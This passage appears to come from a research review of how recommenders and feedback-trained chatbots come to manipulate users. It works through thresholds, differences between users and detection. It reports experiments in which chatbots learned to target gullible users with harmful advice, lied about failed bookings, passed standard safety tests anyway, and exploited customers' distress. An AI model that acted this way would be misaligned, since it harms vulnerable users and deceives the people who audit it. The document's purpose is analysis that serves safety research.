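If training at a long horizon produces no more manipulation than training at a short one, the policy may have nothing to gain from planning, or the learning algorithm may have failed to find the gain. That failure can be very likely for the two-item user. With malleability 0.1 and 20-step sessions, always showing B earns 11.8 without discounting, compared with 10 for always showing A. If the algorithm currently prefers A and picks an item at random one step in ten, it shows B 5 percent of the time, and it shows B seven or more times in only about one session in 30,000. A training run of 10,000 sessions would probably never encounter the higher reward.

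This user is especially hard to learn about because the reward jumps all at once. When the reward rises gradually, as with Kasirzadeh and Evans's news readers, even a single push produces a noisy signal.

Williams and colleagues also point to a weak optimizer to explain why training chatbots over up to ten steps did not significantly increase harm. With their method, new behavior arises only through random variation in the chatbot's replies, which makes long strategies hard to find. They expect manipulation to become more effective as multi-step methods improve.

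The choice of simulated users may also have contributed to the null result. In the main experiments, harmful replies earned good ratings within one or two turns. If the longer runs used similar users, planning ahead may have added little. The result is therefore weak evidence about users whose views a chatbot could change over a long conversation.

When a trained policy doesn't manipulate simulated users, a researcher can check whether the optimizer was too weak or the incentive was missing by writing a manipulative policy by hand and running it on the same users. If the handwritten policy gets more reward than the trained one, the incentive exists and training missed it. If it gets less, there is no incentive to switch to that strategy, though there might be for another. Krueger and colleagues made their prisoner's dilemma extremely simple for a related reason, so that a learner would almost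 certainly act on any incentive that the training procedure exposed.

More recent work on chatbots tries to make long-horizon training effective. *Dialogue Model Optimization via Agent Game and Adaptive Tree-based GRPO* (2026) argues that common reinforcement learning methods favor immediate reward and abandon replies that earn little now but could reveal what the user wants. The paper trains a chatbot with a simulated user that predicts, at every turn, how likely the user is to end the conversation, and the prediction is used as a reward signal. The aim is to keep conversations going by learning about the user. But an algorithm that gets better at accepting less reward now for more later will also get better at finding manipulative strategies that earn little at first and more later.

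*Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (2026) compares training on single replies with training on whole conversations with simulated users. In both cases, the score from the reward model (the program that rates the chatbot) kept rising while performance on a separate benchmark first improved and then declined. The chatbot also exploited some of the same patterns in both, such as asking several questions at once. This resembles Williams and colleagues' finding that a longer horizon mostly brought back exploits that already worked at a short one. But the exploits here targeted weaknesses in the reward model, so they provide little evidence about whether the chatbot could benefit from changing a user.

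Recommender researchers are also building simulated users for longer sessions. *World Model-Guided Reinforcement Learning via Counterfactual User Engagement Simulation* (2026) tests policies over ten rounds with a simulated user whose reactions depend on the user's history. Changing past ratings from five stars to one, for example, sharply lowers the user's predicted interest in related items. The paper compares policies by cumulative reward, which alone can't reveal manipulation. And for the two-item user, ten rounds would be too few for a policy to recover the reward it loses during a preference change that takes five showings or more.

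Training on real conversations could extend the horizon without changing the discount factor. *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* (2025) trains chatbots on users' conversations and long-term histories. Its experiments used a fixed dataset, but it proposes a loop in which a deployed model keeps learning from its conversations. Later versions would then learn from people whom earlier versions had influenced. If the company also kept whichever versions earned the best feedback over several weeks, that selection could reward slow changes in users even though each update optimized only the next reply.

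## Differences between users in tastes and malleability

Whether a system benefits from changing a user depends on how fast that user changes. People probably change at different speeds, but simulations often assume that they all change at the same one. In *Modelling the Closed Loop Dynamics Between a Social Media Recommender System*, 500 users start with different opinions but all have the same susceptibility to recommendations, 0.9. Repeating the simulations with 0.2 for everyone produced similar patterns, but this doesn't show how a mixture of the two kinds of user would behave.

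### The average user

Suppose half of the two-item users have a malleability of 0.1 and the other half 0.01, and the policy can tell the two types apart. A researcher simulates a single user with the average malleability, 0.055.

| User | Malleability | Showings of B needed | Break-even discount factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | 0.1 | 7 | 0.906 |
| Average | 0.055 | 13 | 0.948 |
| Slow | 0.01 | 69 | just above 0.990 |

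At discount factors of 0.93 and 0.97, the policy manipulates only the half of users whose tastes change quickly. A researcher who simulates just the average user concludes that it manipulates no one at 0.93 and everyone at 0.97. Simulating the average user gives the right answer only below 0.906, where no user is worth changing, and above about 0.990, where every user is.

The total reward would not reveal the mistake. At 0.97, the average-user simulation predicts that manipulation adds 3.5 to the reward per user. In the mixture, manipulation adds 6.2 for each fast user and nothing for the slow ones, an average of 3.1 per user. The two averages are close, even though the average-user simulation has twice as many manipulated users.

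It also isn't obvious whether to average the users' malleability or the number of showings they need. The fast and slow users need 38 showings on average, and a user who needs 38 has a break-even discount factor of 0.982. Averaging showings instead of malleability therefore changes the finding at a discount factor of 0.97 from every user being manipulated to none.

A better approach is to work out which users are worth changing and then count them. At 0.97, these are the users with a malleability above about 0.031, and at 0.93 those above about 0.074. Counting them requires the distribution of malleability, not just its mean. *The Effect of People Recommenders on Echo Chambers and Polarization* (2021) does something similar with the probability that a user accepts a recommendation. Its standard model gives all users the same probability, but the paper also tests individual probabilities drawn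 from a uniform and a power-law distribution.

### What each difference can change

Users who start with different tastes are at different distances from the preferences the policy would gain from. If a fast two-item user starts at distance 0.6 from B instead of 1, two showings are enough, and the break-even discount factor falls to 0.71. A user who starts at 0.4 already likes B, so showing B serves their existing taste. Starting taste can therefore change how many showings manipulation takes and whether a recommendation is manipulation at all. It can also affect which users a policy targets. For example, Kasirzadeh and Evans's recommender did not target the centrist news reader. In *The closed loop between opinion formation and personalised recommendations* (2018), personalized recommendations raised the share of clicks more for users with extreme opinions.

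Malleability affects how long it takes for the policy to gain from changing a user, and the gain per step after that depends on the user's feedback. If a fast user who has moved past the halfway point gives B a reward of 0.6 instead of 0.8, the break-even discount factor rises from 0.906 to 0.960. If the reward is 0.5 or less, changing this user never gives the policy a net gain, however malleable they are.

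Real users seem to differ in how they respond to recommendations. In the film simulations by Ungruh and colleagues, with the ItemKNN recommender, one choice model was the worst fit of 14 for 43.3 percent of users but the best fit for 6 percent.

Differences in taste and malleability can also be correlated, and averaging each separately then causes a worse error. Suppose the fast users give B 0.6 once they have moved and the slow users give it 1.0. The average user still has malleability 0.055 and gives B 0.8, so at a discount factor of 0.95 the policy again manipulates the simulated user. But it would now manipulate the fast users only at a discount factor above 0.960 and the slow users only above 0.985, so at 0.95 it would manipulate no real users.

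### Cautious users

Differences in how people choose can also change what a measure means. Aridor, Gonçalves and Sikdar (2019), in *Deconstructing the Filter Bubble*, simulated users who don't know how much they will like an item until they try it. Trying one item also tells them something about similar items. At each step they pick the item with the highest value of

expected enjoyment − ½ × *r* × variance,

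where the variance measures their uncertainty and *r* is their risk aversion.

In one worked example, four items form a ring, and a user tries one and dislikes it, with an enjoyment of −0.5. The user then expects an enjoyment of −0.25 from each of its two neighbors and −0.125 from the item opposite, but is less certain about the opposite item (a variance of 0.94, compared with 0.75 for each neighbor). If the user's risk aversion, *r*, is below 4/3, they try the opposite item next. A more cautious user tries a neighbor, despite expecting to like it less.

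Aridor and colleagues ran 100 populations of 100 users for each combination of settings, with *r* between 0 and 5. Each user chose 20 of 200 items. More cautious users consumed a narrower range, and recommendations reduced this narrowing by showing users how much people in general value each item.

Among users with no risk aversion and no recommendations, those with more varied consumption enjoyed it less, because users who found something good stayed near it. Among highly risk-averse users who got recommendations, those with more varied consumption enjoyed it more. Counting narrow consumption as harm would therefore be wrong for the first group and closer to right for the second.

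This result concerns measurement, not an incentive to manipulate. In the simulation, users' beliefs change but their tastes do not, and the recommender earns no reward. Risk aversion differs between populations but not within them, so cautious and adventurous users never share a platform.

### Habit and planning

In *Mitigating Problematic Social Media Use through Paired Recommender Systems with Contrasting Objectives*, Livella, Bolis and colleagues (2026) gave each simulated user two ways of learning. A habitual system repeats whatever brought reward before, while a goal-directed system plans using a model of the environment. A constant sets the balance between them. The researchers ran 200 simulations of 100,000 steps for each configuration and classified behavior in every 200-step stretch as healthy, addicted, balanced or uncertain.

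The same engagement-maximizing recommender had opposite effects on two populations. Users for whom most content was addictive mostly became addicted, and users for whom most content was not addictive gradually left the platform. This result nearly follows from how the two populations were defined. Livella and colleagues report that addiction arises when the habitual system dominates and when the environment is hard to explore. The role of habit is more informative than the difference between the populations, because a tendency to act on habit does not by itself imply anything about the content.

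*Balancing Benefits and Risks*, an earlier study by the same group (Bolis, Livella and colleagues, 2025), ran 900 simulations per setting and also found fewer addicted users when the goal-directed system had more weight. But it counted users as addicted whenever they weren't following the best long-term policy, which includes users who are just slow to learn. So some of the apparent protection from planning may be faster learning.

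Bolis and colleagues also hid the healthy state from users, and many more became addicted. Oddly, this happened even to purely habitual users, who don't plan and so shouldn't be affected by a wrong picture of the world. The change may have altered the environment itself.

### Estimates from real viewers

Xu, Yi and colleagues (2026), in *Unveiling and Simulating Short-Video Addiction Behaviors via Economic Addiction Theory*, estimated differences between users from data instead of assuming them. One of their datasets covers 10,000 volunteers on a short-video platform. They scored each viewer's preference for a video by the predicted chance of a click plus the fraction watched, and fitted the formula

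score = *aC* − ½*bC*² + *wCT*,

where *C* is the logarithm of watch time and *T* stands for earlier watching in the same session. A positive *w* means that earlier watching makes the current video more rewarding, which Xu and colleagues call addiction.

The estimate of *w* was close to zero for people who had watched fewer than 100 videos, highest for those who had watched 100 to 200, and moderate for those who had watched more than 300. A simulation that gave everyone the average *w* would overstate the effect for the lightest viewers and understate it for those who had watched 100 to 200. A simulation that assumed the heaviest viewers are the most strongly affected would also be inconsistent with these estimates.

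"Addiction" is too strong a name for *w*, though, because the weights in *T* shrink tenfold from one video to the next, so *T* mostly reflects a single video rather than a long habit. Xu and colleagues also conclude that young people are more prone to addiction, based on figures of 35.9, 34.1 and 30.0 percent for young, middle-aged and old users. These add up to 100, so they seem to describe the age mix of the addicted users. Without the age mix of all the volunteers, they don't show which group is most at risk.

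The study does suggest that averages are a sensible starting point for estimating one person's behavior, because one person's data are noisy. Xu and colleagues trained a language model to simulate viewers, first with the average values of *a*, *b* and *w* and then with each user's own. The average error in predicted watch time per session was 2.03, compared with 2.28 for the best rival method, and leaving out either stage made the predictions worse.

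### When the outcome depends on other users

A simulation of one user also misses the influence of other users. Many recommenders use collaborative filtering, which suggests items that similar users have consumed, so what one person sees depends on who else is on the platform. Coppolillo, Mungari and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Drift*, tested this with 2,000 simulated users and a catalog of items, half harmful and half neutral. They called users non-radicalized if at most 20 percent of their past items were harmful, radicalized if at least 80 percent were, and semi-radicalized in between.

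Three constants describe a user's behavior:

- Resistance is the chance of ignoring the recommendations and choosing from the whole catalog.
- Inertia is the chance that a user who does look at the recommendations follows the system's ranking instead of their own taste.
- Randomness is the chance that a user who ignores the recommendations picks an item blindly, for example by a misclick.

One of their two metrics, Delta Target Consumption, is the share of harmful items in a user's full history after the simulation minus the share before it. Suppose a user has consumed 20 items, 2 of them harmful, and then consumes 100 more, 40 of them harmful. The share rises from 10 to 35 percent, so the metric is 25 points. For a user who starts with 200 items, 20 of them harmful, and then consumes the same 100, the share rises only from 10 to 20 percent, so the metric is 10 points. The metric therefore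 makes users with long histories look less affected.

The other metric, the Algorithmic Drift Score, uses a record of how often the user moved from each item to each other item. Let *p* be the probability that a random walk through this record ends on a harmful item if it starts on a harmful one, and *q* the same probability if it starts on a neutral one. The score is

*pq* − (1 − *p*)(1 − *q*),

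which simplifies to *p* + *q* − 1. It runs from −1 (all walks end on neutral items) to 1 (all end on harmful ones). Coppolillo and colleagues write that a score of 0 means no change, but a user who consumed only harmful items before and after would score 1. The score shows drift only in comparison with a baseline, and they do provide one, a simulation of the same users without a recommender.

With resistance at 0.1 and inertia at 0.5, drift was strongest when 90 percent of users were semi-radicalized and 5 percent belonged to each extreme. It was weaker when 60 percent were semi-radicalized, and almost absent when the three groups were equal in size. Semi-radicalized users share items with both extremes, which lets the recommender carry content between them. Whether a non-radicalized person drifts can therefore depend on the platform's mix of users, even if the person's own tastes and habits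 are the same.

Drift also grew as resistance fell from 0.1 to 0 and inertia rose from 0.5 to 1. The model's assumptions nearly guarantee this, since a user with no resistance and full inertia consumes whatever the system ranks highly. More randomness slightly raised harmful consumption among non-radicalized users but left their drift scores unchanged. Someone who has mostly consumed neutral items will often pick a harmful one when choosing at random, so a rise in harmful consumption alone is weak evidence of the recommender's influence.

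Coppolillo and colleagues keep simulated users' tastes fixed, so the drift is in what users consume. The recommender gained nothing from this drift. The experiments also gave the three groups the same resistance and inertia, although the framework allows them to differ. The 2025 journal version adds tests on real-world datasets.

### Changes that cancel out

In this simulation, non-radicalized users drift towards harmful content and radicalized users drift away from it. The two groups are equally large, so the average change across the population could be close to zero even if both groups change a lot. Coppolillo and colleagues avoid this by reporting the groups separately. But their comparison of resistance and inertia uses each group's median, which may hardly change if the recommender affects fewer than half of the users in that group.

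Even the full distribution of opinions can fail to reveal a recommender's effect. *The Impact of Recommendation Systems on Opinion Dynamics* (2023) describes simulations in which the recommender strongly changes individual users' opinions but leaves the distribution across the population unaffected. Suppose 50 people prefer A and 50 prefer B. If 20 from each side switch, surveys before and after will show the same 50-50 split, although 40 percent of people have changed their minds.

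The average change can also differ from the change in every individual user. In the mixed two-item population at a discount factor of 0.97, the fast users end up at B and the slow users stay at distance 1. The average distance is 0.5, as if the policy had moved everyone halfway. Researchers can avoid this mistake by tracking each simulated user and reporting the distribution of changes. This matters most for small susceptible minorities, which barely affect the average.

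### Language models that simulate the same person

When language models play the users, the simulated users may drift towards an average user even if nobody intends it. *Towards Real-world Human Behavior Simulation* (Chen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) compared models from 2025 with records of 200 people on the Chinese video platform Kuaishou, using 19 rates of behavior, such as how often someone likes or shares an item. For real people, the typical distance between parts of one person's history was 0.29 times the distance between different people. For simulated users the ratio was 0.7 to 0.87, so they differed from one another not much more than each one's behavior varied over its own history.

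The simulated users also liked, shared and bought far more often than real users, who gave these positive responses less than 10 percent of the time. In a manipulation test, if users accept almost anything, a policy would lose too few positive responses when it shows unwelcome content now for a later gain.

Mehri, Laban and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring and Mitigating the Distributional Gap Between Real and Simulated User Behaviors*, found a similar problem in conversations with chatbots. They sorted users' behavior into 500 clusters and compared how often the behavior of real and simulated users fell into each. The gap between real users and the best of 24 simulators was about nine times the gap between two samples of real users on coding tasks, and about 20 times on writing tasks.

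Some of this gap is real behavior that the simulators rarely produce. A policy can't learn to exploit a kind of user that is missing from its training, so a simulation without susceptible users may wrongly find no manipulation. *Learning User Representations to Improve Simulation Fidelity* (2026) tries to restore the differences between users by giving the simulator a learned description of each person. Williams and colleagues instead wrote susceptible users into their chatbot experiments by hand, which guarantees that the policy trains on them but requires the researchers to choose their number and traits.

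## The share of susceptible users and how well they can be identified

When simulated users don't change, as in the single-reply chatbot experiments, the finding depends mostly on how many users reward harmful replies and how easily the chatbot can identify those users, both of which the researchers choose.

### When a harmful tactic pays

Suppose a harmful tactic, such as praising a user's plan to gamble away their savings, earns *G* more reward than a safe reply from a susceptible user and *L* less from anyone else. If a share *p* of users is susceptible and the policy treats everyone alike, the average gain is *pG* − (1 − *p*)*L*. The tactic therefore pays only when

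*p* > *L*/(*G* + *L*).

If *G* is 1 and *L* is 0.25, the threshold is 20 percent. When only 2 percent of users are susceptible, using the tactic on everyone loses an average of 0.225 per user.

If some users give a cue, such as a remark that suggests dependence on the chatbot, a policy can use the tactic only on them. The same inequality then applies to those users alone, so the tactic increases expected reward when the probability that a user with the cue is susceptible exceeds *L*/(*G* + *L*).

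If 20 of 1,000 users are susceptible and 90 percent of them show a certain cue, 18 susceptible users show it. If 5 percent of the other 980 users also show it, there are 49 false alarms, so 18 of the 67 users with the cue, or 27 percent, are susceptible, and targeting them is worthwhile. If the false-alarm rate is 10 percent, there are 98 false alarms, only 16 percent of users with the cue are susceptible, and targeting them isn't worthwhile. The break-even false-alarm rate is about 7.3 percent, at which about 20 percent of users with the cue are susceptible.

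Targeting can be very inaccurate even when it increases reward. At the 5 percent false-alarm rate, 49 of the 67 people who get the harmful reply are not susceptible. The policy also gains less than 6 points of reward per 1,000 conversations, so a weak training method could easily fail to find it.

In general, the cue must be more than (*L*/*G*)(1 − *p*)/*p* times as common among susceptible users as among others. The table uses *G* = 1 and *L* = 0.25.

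| Share of susceptible users | How many times as common the cue must be | Break-even false-alarm rate, if the cue catches 90 percent |
|---|---|---|
| 50 percent | No cue needed | None |
| 20 percent | 1 | 90 percent |
| 2 percent | 12 | 7.3 percent |
| 0.15 percent | 166 | 0.54 percent |

The loss *L* matters as much as the share of susceptible users. Mild flattery might lose only 0.01 with users who don't care for it. The threshold is then about 1 percent, so if 2 percent of users are susceptible, flattering everyone gains more than it loses. One would therefore expect mild manipulation to spread to all users and severe manipulation to stay with the users who reward it.

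In a post about their chatbot experiments, Williams and colleagues point out that a chatbot trained on paid raters' feedback generally has no information about the rater who will judge it, so it can learn only tricks that work on raters on average. When a chatbot is trained on user feedback, the conversation contains information about the person who will give the rating.

### Four kinds of conversation

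Williams and colleagues tested chatbots in four settings:

- In the therapy setting, a user describes one of twelve problems, such as drinking, gambling or violence, and often wants approval for giving in to it.
- In the booking setting, a user asks for a flight, hotel, restaurant or event booking. The chatbot's booking tool always fails, and the user can't see the failure.
- In the advice setting, a user is unsure whether to try something harmful, such as smoking. Users who try it have a good experience and then tend to rate the chatbot more highly.
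- In the political setting, a user asks for the chatbot's opinion in words that reveal their own.

Anthropic's language model Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote 128,000 different openings for these conversations. The chatbot in training was Meta's Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that already had safety training. Another copy of Llama predicted the user's rating from 1 to 10, except in the advice setting, where Williams and colleagues found it too unrealistic and used OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini instead.

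In each round, the researchers labeled the highest-rated sixteenth of conversations as thumbs-up and the lowest-rated sixteenth as thumbs-down. They had tried asking the rating model for thumbs directly, but it was bad at giving feedback only occasionally. They then used a training method called Kahneman-Tversky Optimization to make replies like those in the thumbs-up conversations more likely and replies like those in the thumbs-down conversations less likely. They repeated this until ratings stopped rising, then evaluated the highest-rated version because they assumed a company would choose it.

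At first, every simulated user gave exploitable feedback, and harmful behavior appeared within a few rounds. The therapy chatbot encouraged drug use and theft. The booking chatbot falsely told users it had made their booking, or talked them out of wanting one. The advice chatbot left out the risks of what the user was considering, and the political chatbot agreed with extreme views.

Assuming that every user is susceptible is reasonable in the booking setting. In *Targeted Manipulation & Deception*, a talk on the experiments, Carroll (2024) explains that all users want a helpful booking assistant and none can check what it did. A convincing lie therefore carries no penalty with any user until that user discovers it, so the chatbot needs no cue to identify susceptible users.

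The assumption is much less plausible in the therapy setting, where many people would prefer an honest answer. Williams and colleagues therefore divided the simulated users in this setting into two groups and varied the share who were susceptible. For conversations about overspending, they told the rating model that susceptible users want the chatbot to affirm their decision to overspend and that the others want it to tell them not to.

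The second instruction makes *L* large because the other users want the opposite of what susceptible users want. No single reply can please both groups, so the chatbot scores highest by telling them apart. If the other users had been nearly indifferent to a little validation, the same training might have produced a chatbot that validated everyone.

### Finding 2 percent of users

The chatbot could identify susceptible users from notes that supposedly came from earlier conversations. The researchers asked Claude to write character traits implying that these users were gullible or overly dependent on the chatbot, and that the other users were independent.

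Even when only 2 percent of users were susceptible, the chatbot learned to treat those users harmfully. According to Carroll, it treated the other 98 percent appropriately or much as it had before training.

The traits listed in the notes about a user greatly changed the chatbot's advice. In two conversations with nearly identical openings, a restaurant owner named Mateo has yelled at his staff and his wife, and asks for help with his anger. When the notes describe him as receptive to feedback, the chatbot offers to explore the causes of his stress. When they say he believes the chatbot's advice is infallible, it blames his staff and family and urges him to assert his dominance. In another check, a chatbot trained this way discouraged a user from trying methamphetamine by default, but recommended it when the notes listed two traits of a susceptible user and nothing else.

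Susceptible users' share of the population had little effect on how much they were harmed. Williams and colleagues suggest that the absolute number of examples matters instead. They compare this to how a language model can learn about Paris without 5 percent of its training data being about Paris. *LLM Hypnosis* (2025) supports the general idea, since it found that a small amount of malicious feedback from ordinary users was enough to spread false information through a model's answers.

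The threshold gives another reason. If the notes are a nearly perfect cue, a user whose notes suggest gullibility has a close to 100 percent chance of being susceptible, whether susceptible users make up 2 percent of all users or half of them. Their share then doesn't affect the incentive, only how many examples the chatbot can learn from. With a less reliable cue, the share would affect the incentive too.

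The way the researchers selected training examples may also have made the share of susceptible users matter less. Suppose a round has 1,600 conversations, 32 of them with susceptible users, and 100 conversations get a thumbs-up and 100 a thumbs-down. Early in training, the chatbot gives nearly everyone safe replies, which susceptible users dislike. If the researchers rank all conversations together, all 32 conversations with susceptible users could end up in the bottom 100. Susceptible users would then supply 32 percent of the negative examples while making up 2 percent of users.

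Ranking the two groups separately would put only two of the 32 conversations in each set. But it would guarantee that the positive examples included susceptible users, and a harmful reply would have to outrank only other replies to susceptible users, not the best safe replies to everyone else. The paper doesn't make clear which method the researchers used. It describes the algorithm as ranking all conversations, but counts susceptible and other therapy users as separate sub-environments.

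On a real platform, users decide whether to rate a reply, so neither method would fully describe which feedback enters training. If susceptible users rate replies more often than others, they make up a larger share of the feedback than of the population.

### Weaker cues

A note that calls someone gullible is an unusually direct cue. Williams and colleagues worried about this, so they tested four other versions of the therapy setting, apparently with half of the users susceptible.

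| What the chatbot could use | Result |
|---|---|
| No notes, but a fairly revealing first message | It learned harmful behavior faster than with the notes |
| No notes and a subtle first message | It struggled to tell users apart with one turn, but not with two |
| Identical openings for both groups | 75 percent of conversations with susceptible users were harmful, and 20 percent of those with others |
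| Notes that differed only in favorite color | It learned harmful behavior faster than with the traits |

In the last version, susceptible users liked red and the others liked blue. The result is good evidence that the chatbot does not need to understand that gullible people are easy to exploit. It can use any trait that reliably predicts who rewards harmful replies. But no harmless preference separates real users so reliably, and the speed of learning in this case is weak evidence of how fast a chatbot would learn to use realistic cues.

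Real cues would more often be weak, but several can add up. If three traits are independent of one another and each is three times as common among susceptible users as among others, the combination of all three is 27 times as common. When 2 percent of users are susceptible, the factor needed is 12 (see the table above), so three such traits are enough but two, with a factor of 9, are not. Remembering more about users can therefore give a chatbot an incentive it would otherwise lack. Williams and colleagues say they used the notes partly as a substitute for what a chatbot could learn over a very long conversation.

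The version with identical openings is the most informative about mistakes, because the chatbot had to work out the user's type during the conversation. Harmful conversations were 3.75 times as common with susceptible users as with others, so if half of all users are susceptible, 79 percent of harmful conversations involve one.

If the same rates held but 2 percent of users were susceptible, 1,000 users would produce 15 harmful conversations with susceptible users and 196 with others. Only 7 percent of harmful conversations would then be with users who reward the harmful behavior. The tactic would increase total reward only if it gained at least 13 times as much per harmful conversation with a susceptible user as it lost per harmful conversation with anyone else.

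The rates would probably change, since training would favor a policy that uses the tactic more selectively or never uses it. Williams and colleagues expect a change for the same reason, writing that when the chatbot is unsure about a user, "the expected reward for the harmful behavior will depend on the base rate".

The experiments therefore demonstrate targeting when susceptible users are rare but clearly marked, and when they are common but harder to recognize. They don't demonstrate it when susceptible users are both rare and hard to recognize, which is where the threshold matters most. A simulation in which only 2 percent of users are susceptible and their openings are identical to everyone else's would be a much harder test and could well find no targeting.

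### Other models and attempted fixes

Williams and colleagues repeated the training with the 2, 9 and 27 billion parameter versions of Google's Gemma 2. These models also learned to exploit the feedback, so the result isn't peculiar to Llama. All of the models are old and small by the standards of late 2026, though, and Eshuijs and colleagues later found that larger models could exploit the feedback more or less than smaller ones, depending on the setting.

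Williams and colleagues also tried two ways to prevent the harm. They first mixed ordinary safety training into every round, which made little difference in the therapy setting, even when safety examples were as much as 75 percent of the training data.

They then had GPT-4o-mini remove harmful conversations from the training data. This often reduced harm, but not reliably. In the therapy setting, the chatbot still learned extreme behavior from the milder conversations that remained, and the filter eventually rejected almost all of its conversations. In the booking setting, the chatbot stopped lying about bookings and instead discouraged users from making them. It warned one user who wanted a film festival pass that reading subtitles for several films can be tiring.

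The filter removed examples of harmful replies but did not change the users' preferences. Among the replies that passed, those slightly closer to what susceptible users wanted still earned higher ratings. Filtering may work better against tactics that are harmful in every form, because they have no mild version to learn from.

### Why standard tests missed the targeting

Williams and colleagues gave the trained chatbots two tests of sycophancy (telling people what they want to hear) and one of toxic language. Higher scores are worse.

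| Test | Before training | After training, all therapy users susceptible | After training, 2 percent susceptible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy in answers | 0.14 | 0.21 | 0.13 |
| Sycophancy in feedback | 0.31 | 0.31 | 0.30 |
| Toxic language | 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.10 |

Two of the three scores rose after training when all users were susceptible, but all three fell slightly when only 2 percent were. A chatbot can therefore score as safe as the original on these tests while encouraging its most dependent users to take drugs.

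The likely reason is that the chatbot has learned to give harmful replies only to users with certain traits, and the test questions contain no sign of those traits. In the discussion below their post, Williams and colleagues guess that adding the character traits to the test questions would produce much worse scores, and say that checking this would take few resources.

Safety training made the tests even more misleading in the therapy setting. After Williams and colleagues added it, the sycophancy scores fell to 0.06 and 0.24 and the toxicity score fell to 0.04, but the chatbot remained harmful to the simulated users.

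General tests can also miss manipulation because it varies from one task to another. *Manipulation Is Task-Dependent* (Zaman, Nordby and Heiding) ranked six frontier models by how often they manipulated in each of six environments. The average correlation between the rankings was 0.055, so a model's rank in one environment barely helped predict its rank in another. Each correlation is very noisy with only six models, but an average this close to zero suggests that one manipulation benchmark can't substitute for the others.

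Random checks of real conversations can miss susceptible users entirely. If 2 percent of conversations involve susceptible users, a sample of 100 has a 13 percent chance of including none. If the share is 0.15 percent, an auditor needs about 2,000 conversations for a 95 percent chance of including at least one. Deliberately adding cues to test conversations takes much less work, but the auditor has to guess which cues matter, and few would think to try favorite colors.

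### Chatbots that use a customer's weakness

Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026) tested whether chatbots use such cues without any training on user feedback. In *The Customer Never Sees the Goal*, they gave 15 language models the role of a company's customer assistant, with hidden instructions to steer the customer towards a particular choice. They first found which of two options each model recommended without these instructions, then made the other option the company's goal.

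In one example, a customer who is very short of money asks an airline's assistant whether to accept a $420 refund or a $150 voucher. The assistant picks the refund 20 times out of 20 when it has no hidden goal. When instructed to promote the voucher, it cites the customer's tight finances as a reason to take it.

Each customer disclosed one of four situations, and a matched customer stated the opposite, such as that money was not an issue. The researchers measured how much the hidden goal increased replies that used the disclosed situation to push the customer, then subtracted the same increase for the matched customer. Across the nine open models, with the company's goal stated plainly in the instructions, the results were:

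| What the customer disclosed | Extra exploitation compared with the matched customer |
|---|---|
| Financial strain | 10.4 percentage points |
| Distress | 6.7 points |
| Having no one to talk to | No effect |
| Little knowledge of the subject | −3.4 points |

Fourteen of the 15 models pushed the hidden goal, while the exception, GPT-6.1-sol, did so in at most 2.1 percent of replies. Twelve models used customers' distress or financial strain to push the goal. Assistants exploited a customer's lack of knowledge less than a customer's claim to be well informed, perhaps because customers who make that claim are easy to flatter. A simulation with a single "vulnerable" type of user could miss this difference.

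These experiments suggest that many chatbots can already recognize a plainly stated weakness and use it, so a policy trained on feedback wouldn't have to learn that skill from scratch. But Jiang and colleagues did not measure whether the tactic works better on customers in distress. The assistants received no reward for success and no penalty for pushing the wrong person, so the study does not estimate *G* or *L*. The share of vulnerable customers also plays no role, because the researchers created equal numbers of vulnerable and matched customers.

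The study also trained programs to detect exploitation from the assistant's reply alone. They were right 79 percent of the time on test sets in which half the replies were exploitative. If only 2 percent of real replies were exploitative, and a program misclassified 21 percent of both exploitative and non-exploitative replies, about 93 percent of its alarms would be false.

### Vulnerable users in real traffic

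The most widely reported figures on vulnerable chatbot users come from OpenAI, which estimated in October 2025 that 0.15 percent of ChatGPT's weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent (SiliconANGLE, 2025). A further 0.07 percent showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. The Australian Psychological Society's *ChatGPT sees one million users in mental distress* puts these groups at 1.2 million and 560,000 people, based on the 800 million weekly users ChatGPT had at the time. The news site DIGIT reports that OpenAI also put the share of weekly users with signs of emotional attachment to or reliance on ChatGPT at 0.15 percent.

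The three figures add up to 0.37 percent if no one belongs to more than one group, but the combined share could be as low as 0.15 percent if the groups overlap completely. Both are well below the 2 percent that Williams and colleagues simulated. However, using either as *p* in the formula would be a mistake.

OpenAI counted signs of distress or attachment, not positive feedback on harmful replies. Someone in a suicidal crisis may be appalled by a reply that encourages suicide, and a healthy person may reward a chatbot for endorsing a foolish investment. The true share of susceptible users could therefore be lower or much higher than OpenAI's figures, and it probably differs between tactics. Users who show signs of emotional reliance are the closest match to the gullible, dependent users in the therapy experiment, but those signs don't show how they would rate harmful advice.

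The share also depends on the period measured. The yearly share of users who show signs of suicidal planning would equal the weekly 0.15 percent if the same people showed them every week, but would approach 8 percent if they were entirely different people each week. A chatbot that keeps learning for a year could therefore receive feedback from many more vulnerable people than a weekly figure includes.

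Even if the share of susceptible users were known, their share of the training examples would be different. OpenAI reports signs of emotional reliance in 0.15 percent of users but only 0.03 percent of messages, presumably because most messages from these users contain no such signs. These users could instead be overrepresented in ratings. If users who depend on a chatbot rated its replies ten times as often as everyone else, 0.15 percent of users would supply about 1.5 percent of the ratings.

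Measurement errors are a serious problem when susceptible users are rare. Suppose 0.05 percent of users are susceptible, and a detector finds all of them but also wrongly flags 0.1 percent of the other users. The measured share is then about 0.15 percent, and about two thirds of the flagged users aren't susceptible.

Even a tiny share of users can produce plenty of training data. If 1 percent of the 1.2 million people with signs of suicidal planning each rated one reply a week, the company would get 12,000 ratings a week from them. If Williams and colleagues are right that the absolute number of examples matters most for learning, a large platform probably has enough, even for groups far smaller than 2 percent.

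For a policy, the harder requirement is a reliable enough cue. At a share of 0.15 percent, with *G* at 1 and *L* at 0.25, the cue has to be 166 times as common among susceptible users as among others. An explicit statement of intent might meet that standard, and OpenAI counted people because their conversations contained signs that a program could detect. The count therefore misses people who would reward a harmful reply but write nothing unusual, who are also the hardest for a policy to target.

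## Robustness checks and ensembles of user models

Nobody knows the right discount factor, preference-update rule or share of susceptible users for a real platform. Researchers can still test how much a finding about manipulation depends on each of these by changing the simulated user and rerunning the experiment. These checks range from varying one number to training a policy on several user models at once.

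### One parameter at a time

The easiest check is to change one parameter and leave the others alone. This shows whether the finding depends on that parameter near the original settings, and at what value the finding reverses. The critical polarization factor of about 1.036 for Kasirzadeh and Evans's strong-left reader is a result of this kind.

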